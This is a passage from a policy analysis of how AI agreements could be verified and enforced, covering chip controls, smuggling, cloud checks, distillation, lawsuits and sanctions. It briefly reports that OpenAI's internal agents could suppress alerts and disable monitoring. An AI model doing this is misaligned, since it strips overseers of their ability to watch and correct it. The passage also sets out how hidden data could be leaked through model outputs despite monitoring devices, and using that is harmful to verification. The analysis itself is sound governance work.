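1. The device hashes the data going in and out, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The company watches the same line to make sure nothing else leaks.
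2. The company stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the company sends the matching data to a separate, secure group of computers.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared work and report whether the results match. The inspectors see the verdict, not the data.

A dishonest company could try to smuggle out the results of undeclared work by hiding them in innocent traffic. To prevent this, the device rewrites unused parts of each message and sends messages on a fixed schedule. Hiding information in a model's answers is harder to prevent, because small hardware variations can change an answer slightly, so inspectors have to tolerate some differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance allows about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips producing 2,000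 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the models' calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have made progress towards that.

The design has other limits. It makes the results of secret work hard to remove but doesn't directly prevent the work. Someone also has to guard the building against hidden radios and extra cables. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device in hardware, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

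Inspectors could also add up the hours the chips spend on each task. A centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run needs about 69 million at 40% of top speed. If the company can account for more than 68% of the total, too little remains for a secret run of that size. With a million chips, it would have to account for about 97%.

Accounting for chip time makes it much harder to rule out secret use of a finished model than secret training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters could produce a billion tokens a day on about 30 H100s at the same 40% efficiency. That would be enough for 1,000 agents writing a million tokens each, but would use only 0.03% of the 100,000-chip centre's capacity.

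### How ready the methods are

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification that could reinforce one another. Three use technology: security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues designed these layers for rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not cover the small group of chips in the last example.

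Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, but some are closer to ready than others. The three that rely on people need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff or skilled liars. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart likewise judged that most verification methods needed years of development, but they thought engineers could design and test a secure processor for inspectors to attach to existing chips in under two years. They argue that until the technology is ready, governments can often send inspectors into data centres instead. That requires more trust from the company, or more power over it.

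### When cooperation ends

These sources of information depend on cooperation to different degrees:

| Source | Needs from the company | Needs from the state | What remains if the company withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | No consent, only staff who know | Courts and officials that protect them | Most of it, unless staff become afraid |
| Voluntary audit | Access and permission to publish | Very little | What auditors already know and may disclose |
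| Compulsory audit | Compliance | Power to demand access and punish refusal | Penalties, and possibly a search |
| Workload records | Monitoring devices, stored data and guarded buildings | A law or treaty, and access for inspectors | Old hashes, and proof that new ones have stopped |

A company's refusal to be inspected can be evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume a violation when someone won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear inspections. How strong the evidence is depends on how often honest companies refuse. If 80% of violators and 5% of honest companies would refuse a compulsory inspection, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 16. If the inspection were voluntary, and the same share of violators but half of honest companies would refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the factor would be only 1.6. A legal duty to accept inspections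 therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, as well as making it punishable.

A company in a country with courts and a free press can end a voluntary audit, but it can't easily stop all its staff from talking. Employees can go to a regulator, a court or a newspaper, and they can find another job. The OpenAI case shows that a lot of information can come out this way, but that it can come late. The newspaper published the employees' warnings in September, about two months after the attack.

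A state project can close all these routes at once. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then developed such weapons at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Its buildings were not secret, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not get a detailed account from a senior insider until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. When British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave evasive answers.

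If 3,000 people understood the programme's real purpose over 15 years, one such disclosure is a rate of about one per 45,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 informed staff would have less than a 0.5% chance of exposure in a year. The figure of 3,000 is a guess, and one case can't establish a rate, especially since intelligence services may have had sources they never revealed. Still, the case suggests that a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak when people can be imprisoned for talking.

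Technical records would help detect a state project only if the state had agreed to install the equipment before it wanted to cheat. Otherwise, foreign governments would have to rely mainly on their intelligence agencies, the only layer in Baker and colleagues' list that may work without that state's consent.

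## Controlling chips, cloud computing and access to models

A developer that ignores regulators still depends on other companies. It has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company, and it may want another developer's model to learn from. A government can regulate those suppliers without the developer's consent, and sometimes without knowing that the developer exists. This is a reason to doubt the fourth premise, that nobody can stop a dangerous project even after somebody finds it.

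This changes the earlier calculation, in which a project went unstopped with probability 1 − *ps*. Let *a* be the chance that a project can get the computing power it needs. If the three chances are independent, the project goes ahead unstopped with probability *a*(1 − *ps*). Suppose officials get no better at finding or stopping projects, so *p* and *s* both stay at 50%, but controls on suppliers cut *a* from 100% to 40%. The chance that the project goes ahead unstopped then falls from 75% to 30%.

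### Why a few suppliers matter so much

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to others. A factory prints each design onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also joins the processor and memory together, and no other company can do this on a comparable scale.

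A developer can't get around these companies by building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide, and will probably remain so for some years. In the worst case, governments could halt production of new chips. At least the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to agree, and their companies would lose a great deal of money.

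Chips are harder to control further along the supply chain. A chip finished by TSMC may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone uses it, and each sale is another chance for it to reach an unauthorized buyer.

### Export controls on chips and equipment

An export control forbids companies from sending listed goods to listed places without a licence. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has to follow them too.

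These controls depend mainly on where a buyer is located or where its parent company is headquartered. They affect Z.ai and China's military laboratories, but not the Texas company that refuses testing. They block careful and reckless Chinese laboratories alike, but allow a reckless American laboratory to buy as many chips as it can afford. Export controls are therefore a tool for slowing a rival country, and they improve safety only to the extent that the rival's developers are the dangerous ones.

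By December 2026, Congress was close to tightening the controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that party leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that a vote was possible that week.

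| Measure | Main effect | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Licences for foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and 30 days for Congress to block other licences | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking of advanced chips shipped abroad | In the defence bill |
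| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | In the defence bill, in a softened form |

Negotiators weakened the MATCH Act before adding it. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the weakened version would require them to get American permission. These machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so a supplier keeps some control over a machine it sold years ago.

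It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese developers have also rented chips in other countries, which suggests they can't get enough at home. But their best open-weight models are only four to ten months behind the frontier.

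The cost to suppliers is easier to measure. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

### How many chips get through

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then move them to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist relied heavily on press reports of smuggling and had to guess how much journalists had missed.

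The range is too wide to tell whether the controls work. If the chips were all H100s in one place, 10,000 would take most of a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 140,000 would take three weeks. In practice, smuggled chips probably go to many buyers, few of whom could train a frontier model alone.

In July 2025, the Financial Times used a different method, examining sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people involved in the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, that is 40,000 chips, or fewer if buyers paid a premium for smuggled goods. The $1 billion figure is a minimum because it includes only deals that reporters could trace.

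Prosecutions give firmer evidence about particular cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a June report by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, based on NBC's coverage. The indictment alleges that the group set up thousands of non-working replica servers to fool auditors, which would mean the auditors counted servers without checking whether the chips inside worked.

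Prosecutions don't reveal what share of smuggling officials catch. If the goods in the March case had all been chips worth $25,000 each, there would have been 100,000 of them, about 70% of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all of 2024. The true number was lower because servers contain other expensive parts, but a single alleged scheme on this scale still makes the bottom of their range look too low for more recent years.

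On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

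The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, and it carries weight because Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the problem. These accounts don't include an estimate from Huang of how much smuggling occurs.

### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record each chip's identity, owner and location from the factory onwards. Belfield's plan starts with unique identifiers and a register, then adds random audits, and only later depends on security features inside the chip.

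Random audits can be cheap because inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 5% of them. Inspectors who ask to see 60 random chips have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. If the company has sold only 1%, they need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. Sampling works only if the company can't substitute other chips. In the Houston case, prosecutors said that members of the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A secret key built into the chip, which an inspector can test electronically, would be much harder to fake than a label.

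Location verification could replace some of the visits. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using its secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, and signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives through fibre *t* seconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 100,000*t* kilometres away. For example, if a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying a reply can only make the chip seem further away.

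On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their replies to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is probably around 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

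Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify a building. The methods also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the test even if a Chinese developer is renting it.

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of chip tracking. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in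 writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose whether to require electronic location checks or only periodic audits. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company could move or borrow equipment before an audit it knew was coming. The replica servers alleged in the March indictment support that objection. Rehman also criticises the bill for giving the department up to a year after it became law to impose the first requirements.

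Tracking can't recover chips that are already missing, and smugglers won't install Nvidia's software. But if a chip stops replying, the manufacturer learns when it went missing and who had it last. The manufacturer could then refuse to sell that customer more chips, so intermediaries that depend on future orders could lose business by smuggling.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

A developer that can't buy chips can rent them over the internet. Until November 2026, American rules restricted this kind of use by Chinese companies much less tightly than they restricted shipping advanced chips to China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the committee's chair, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

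The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said the remote-access rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies.

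*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a data centre needs a licence once it supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale used in export rules, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would take ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But if the limit applies to each data centre separately, a developer could get the 30,000 chips in the earlier example by renting from about 40 data centres.

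To follow a rule like this, a cloud company has to check, much as a bank does, who owns each company it serves, who is paying and whether several customers are really one. Such a rule is the tool most likely to affect a covert private developer, whatever its nationality, because the provider can end the service at once, while a chip that someone has already bought is much harder to take back.

Large training runs are the easiest to check. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, renting the chips for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $170 million. Few customers spend that much, and vetting each one carefully would add little to the cost. A group that wants to retrain a downloaded model on 128 H100s for a week would pay about $54,000, and its order would look like thousands of others. Identity checks strict enough to stop that group would also burden many universities and small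 companies.

A developer can also split its order among several providers, so that each sees only an ordinary customer. Regulators could have providers report large or suspicious orders to a central office, as banks do with suspicious payments. Belfield wrote in 2024 that American companies already had to report large computing jobs for foreign customers under the Biden order, which Trump later revoked. The new rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it doesn't cover an American company that rents 30,000 chips for a secret project.

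### Chips in return for oversight

These rules mostly limit who may have chips. A government could also set terms for buyers, as in Belfield's proposal to make large purchases conditional on oversight.

In the earlier inequality, a developer agrees to voluntary testing when *b* + *R* + *qL* > *c*. Suppose the Texas company plans to buy 100,000 chips, worth $2.5 billion, and will lose them all if it refuses to be tested. *L* is then at least $2.5 billion, and *q* is close to 1 because everyone knows that it refused. The company can still legally refuse, but it could hardly compete at the frontier without new chips, and almost any plausible cost of testing is smaller than the cost of refusing.

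Nvidia already imposes its own conditions on customers. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and what each one needs before it allocates any chips, and that Nvidia can take the chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Demand exceeds supply, so buyers have little choice but to accept. These conditions don't concern the safety of AI models, but they show that a dominant supplier can impose intrusive terms on its customers quickly and without a new law.

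Leaving safety conditions to Nvidia would be unwise, since it profits from selling as many chips as possible. Conditions on Nvidia's sales would also affect Google much less than its competitors, because Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, designs many of its own chips. A condition on manufacturing at TSMC would affect both Nvidia and Google, but would need Taiwan's support. American export law covers goods and technology going to foreign buyers, so conditions on sales within the United States would presumably need a new statute.

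Conditional supply works slowly against a developer that already has plenty of chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, a company cut off today would keep the capacity it has, but its share of the total would fall by half in one year and by three-quarters in two. The company might finish a dangerous model in the meantime.

Conditions on chip sales can influence buyers only if the buyers are able to meet them. A ban on Blackwell sales to China gives Chinese developers no reason to accept inspections, because they will be refused the chips anyway. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would instead offer chips to any country with certified regulation. Washington might reasonably decide that keeping the chips from China's military is more important, but it can't offer China the same chips as a reward for good behaviour while banning their sale.

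### Learning from another company's model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer needs only an account, not the stronger model's weights. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard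 technique.

That defence is correct about the technique but doesn't answer the complaint about accounts. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account is easy to mistake for normal use. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the American compute threshold, so controls on chips would do little to prevent it.

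People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement, and both have an interest in the answer, since the American version makes Chinese progress look borrowed. One test is whether the gap widens after American companies block more of the accounts used for distillation. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because a developer still needs chips and skill to train a good model before another model's answers can improve it.

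AI companies can verify their customers' identities, limit how much each account can query a model, and hide the model's raw reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and hiding the reasoning makes it harder for outside researchers to notice when a model is planning something harmful.

### Whether the controls undermine themselves

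Critics of export controls argue that they speed up China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its chips. If China became self-sufficient, Washington would lose its influence over Chinese developers, including the ability to offer chips in return for oversight. Beijing has publicly objected on different grounds, denouncing the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

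Supporters reply that China was spending heavily on chip independence years before 2022, so continued sales would not have ended the effort. They also say equipment controls solve the Huawei problem, because a company with plenty of customers still can't make many advanced chips without the right machines. This is a good argument for controlling equipment at least as tightly as chips, but it is weaker over the long term, since China has a strong incentive to develop its own lithography machines and may eventually succeed.

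Another objection is the burden on lawful buyers. A hospital in Brazil that nobody suspects of anything may now have to wait for a supplier to get a licence. Foreign customers may also worry that a chip that reports its location could report other things, or that Washington could make the manufacturer switch it off. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about such risks in July 2025, and Nvidia denied building in any "kill switches". Supporters of tracking answer that reliable checks could speed up export approvals and increase sales. Sputnik's account of the NBC report attributes this argument to three companies that develop tracking technology and would profit from the requirement. The argument may still be right, because governments already license some buyers they wouldn't otherwise trust when they can inspect how the goods are used.

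The controls also become less effective as dangerous models need less computing power. If algorithms improve fourfold each year, as assumed earlier, a project that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 1,900 in two years, and even the lowest estimate of smuggling in 2024 would supply five such projects. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that there is no project size below which tracking fails, because each chip has its own record. They accept that stealing enough chips during transport becomes easier, and that secret factories for simpler chips could eventually become practical. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so controls could keep a smuggler behind those companies even once the controls can no longer prevent it from building a dangerous model.

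### When the weights are public

None of these tools can undo the release of an open-weight model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second home connection can download it in a little over an hour. If 10,000 people have copies and the authorities delete 99.9% of them, ten copies remain, and each can be used to make thousands more.

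In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies continued to circulate. The same would happen after a theft, so a company can permanently lose control of weights it never intended to publish. Belfield, citing RAND's security levels, wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was yet likely to stop organised criminals or dishonest employees.

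Chip controls come too late because training, the expensive part of the work, is over. A server with eight H100s has enough memory to run the 500-billion-parameter model and costs about $20 an hour to rent at the price given earlier. Cloud providers could not check the identity of everyone who places an order that small. Controls on chips and cloud computing can still limit how many copies of the model a person runs at once, which matters if an attack needs thousands of agents but much less if it needs only one.

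Any effective control therefore has to come before release, and only Beijing is well placed to impose one on Z.ai. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

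The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. Licensing could still let Chinese officials examine a dangerous model before anyone can download it, and no American rule now provides for such a review. It is uncertain whether officials would use the review to protect people in other countries, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

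## Acting against a developer that has been found

Controls on suppliers can make a dangerous project slower and more expensive. If it goes ahead anyway, somebody has to stop it, and the chance of stopping it, *s*, depends heavily on how long the response takes. Suppose a training run lasts four and a half months, about the longest that Parshall thinks is worth starting at today's pace, and officials discover it at a random moment. A response that takes *t* months has a probability of 1 − *t*/4.5 of arriving before the run ends. A court order that takes a week arrives in time about 95% of the time, and one that takes two months 56% of the time. Sanctions that need a year to work would always be too late to stop the run. Officials might still seize the finished model if nobody has copied it.

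### Companies within reach of a court

A court can stop the Texas company completely, because its buildings, bank accounts and staff are all within some judge's jurisdiction. Officials usually begin with a subpoena, a demand for documents or sworn testimony. If the company refuses, they can ask a judge to enforce it, and if it defies the judge, it risks daily fines, or jail for the executives responsible. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary injunction can be issued within days if waiting would cause serious harm, but a permanent one normally requires a trial.

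Officers with a warrant or a forfeiture order can also take the chips. In the Houston smuggling case, they seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Turning off the electricity can be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort for a monitored facility, because its operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. Belfield proposes halting training runs that break the rules and, depending on who was to blame, punishing the data centre as well as the developer.

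A judge can act only against a developer that has broken the law, and refusing a CAISI test is not illegal. American officials and campaigners have therefore relied on general laws on consumer protection, competition and public safety.

| Action | Legal basis | What it could compel | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI | Power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony, and possibly changes to products later | Document demands to both companies, then testimony demands to Anthropic executives on 26 October |
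| Public Citizen and others against five AI companies | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to developing and deploying new models | Began 12 November, no ruling or response by the next day |
| California against OpenAI | Public nuisance | Changes to business practices and surrender of profits | Began 16 November, and OpenAI says the state has singled it out |

The FTC is furthest along in gathering information. Its demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models that it had built from users' photos without proper consent.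 But the FTC's authority here concerns deception and unfair harm to consumers, so it would have little to investigate if a covert developer had no customers and had made no public promises.

California's case is about danger to the public at large. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A case like this can take a very long time. Local governments in California began suing makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A temporary injunction could come much sooner, but it has to be specific. A judge could forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests on computers connected to the internet, but an order to "stop building unsafe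 models" would be too vague to enforce.

The nonprofits want much more. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they are asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that this kind of loss can qualify. Showing that the companies' work is illegal will be harder. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the groups call unlawful. No statute in force bans either one, so the groups rely on broader claims that the companies endanger public health and interfere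 with other people's property. A trial judge seems unlikely to halt most of an industry on that basis. Even if one did, Z.ai and every other developer outside the case could continue.

Some prosecutors also want to make executives pay. In June, Florida sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, seeking damages, surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At the maximum penalty, 250,000 violations would total $2.5 billion, the loss needed in the earlier example to deter a developer with a 20% chance of being caught. Penalties could reach that total if a judge counts each misled user as a separate violation. Companies can often insure executives against civil losses or reimburse them, but nobody can serve a prison sentence for them. Prison would require a criminal offence,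 and the main American laws on frontier models provide only for civil penalties.

Every company in these cases except SpaceX's division took part in a voluntary scheme described earlier, and that division took over xAI, which had also agreed to testing. The evidence often comes from the companies themselves. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that published nothing would have been harder to sue, and others may decide to publish less as a result. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. A similar rule for AI incidents would reduce the legal risk of reporting them without protecting a company that hid what it knew.

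### Companies abroad

A government can rarely shut down a foreign company's data centre, but it can exclude the company from its market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its published weights remained available. A company that gives its model away loses less revenue from exclusion than one that sells a service.

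Sanctions affect more of a company's business. A government can freeze a developer's assets, forbid its own citizens and companies to deal with the developer, and punish foreigners who continue to do so. Most international banks need access to dollars, so they tend to obey American sanctions even when their own governments disagree. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions involving sanctioned countries. A developer that lost its banks, investors and cloud providers at once might not survive without help from its government.

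Narrower restrictions have had less obvious effects. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American goods. A year later the company sold shares in Hong Kong, and by October 2026 it had the strongest open-weight model for hacking. The listing didn't stop the company, though it might have done even better without it.

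The remaining option is to put pressure on the country where the developer works. This is most promising if that country needs something from the countries applying the pressure. Under American pressure, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply similar pressure to whole countries.

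China can push back against American restrictions. In a truce in late 2025, Washington suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Because each side can do the other this much harm, Washington is unlikely to risk a trade war over one company unless it thinks the danger is extreme. Beijing might still act against a Chinese developer on its own if it believed that the developer's model threatened China too.

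### A state that keeps going

North Korea's nuclear programme suggests that finding a state's project may not be enough to stop it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors found signs of several operations in the samples they analysed, so North Korea might be hiding more plutonium. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, after talks with the United States, but the dispute over inspections continued.

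The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. It negotiated instead, and that October North Korea agreed to remain in the treaty and freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until 2002, when the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017.

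Other governments had strong evidence of a North Korean violation 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, so *p* was high and *s* was low. A bargain stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, which was more than punishment achieved. The UN imposed sanctions only after the test, when North Korea already had what it wanted, and the government could pass much of the hardship on to its population. Iraq gave inspectors far more access than North Korea did, but only after losing a war.

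The comparison with North Korea is too pessimistic in one respect. North Korea had its own uranium mines and built its reactor with fairly old technology, whereas a frontier AI project needs chips that only a few companies can make. A small state that hid such a project would probably be easier to cut off than North Korea was. The United States and China are different, because they already have large stocks of chips, as well as nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

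The comparison is too optimistic in other respects. North Korea's slow progress gave other countries more than a decade to negotiate, while an AI project might give them a few months. Other countries could also still deter North Korea from using its bombs by threatening to retaliate, but such threats don't work on a model whose makers have lost control of it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

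Some strategists would rely on threats to stop a project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, predict that powerful states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival lasting dominance. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

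A state could start by secretly degrading a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none should try for dominance. But the threat works only if rivals can see a project, damage it, agree roughly on what would provoke an attack, and keep the attack from becoming a wider war.

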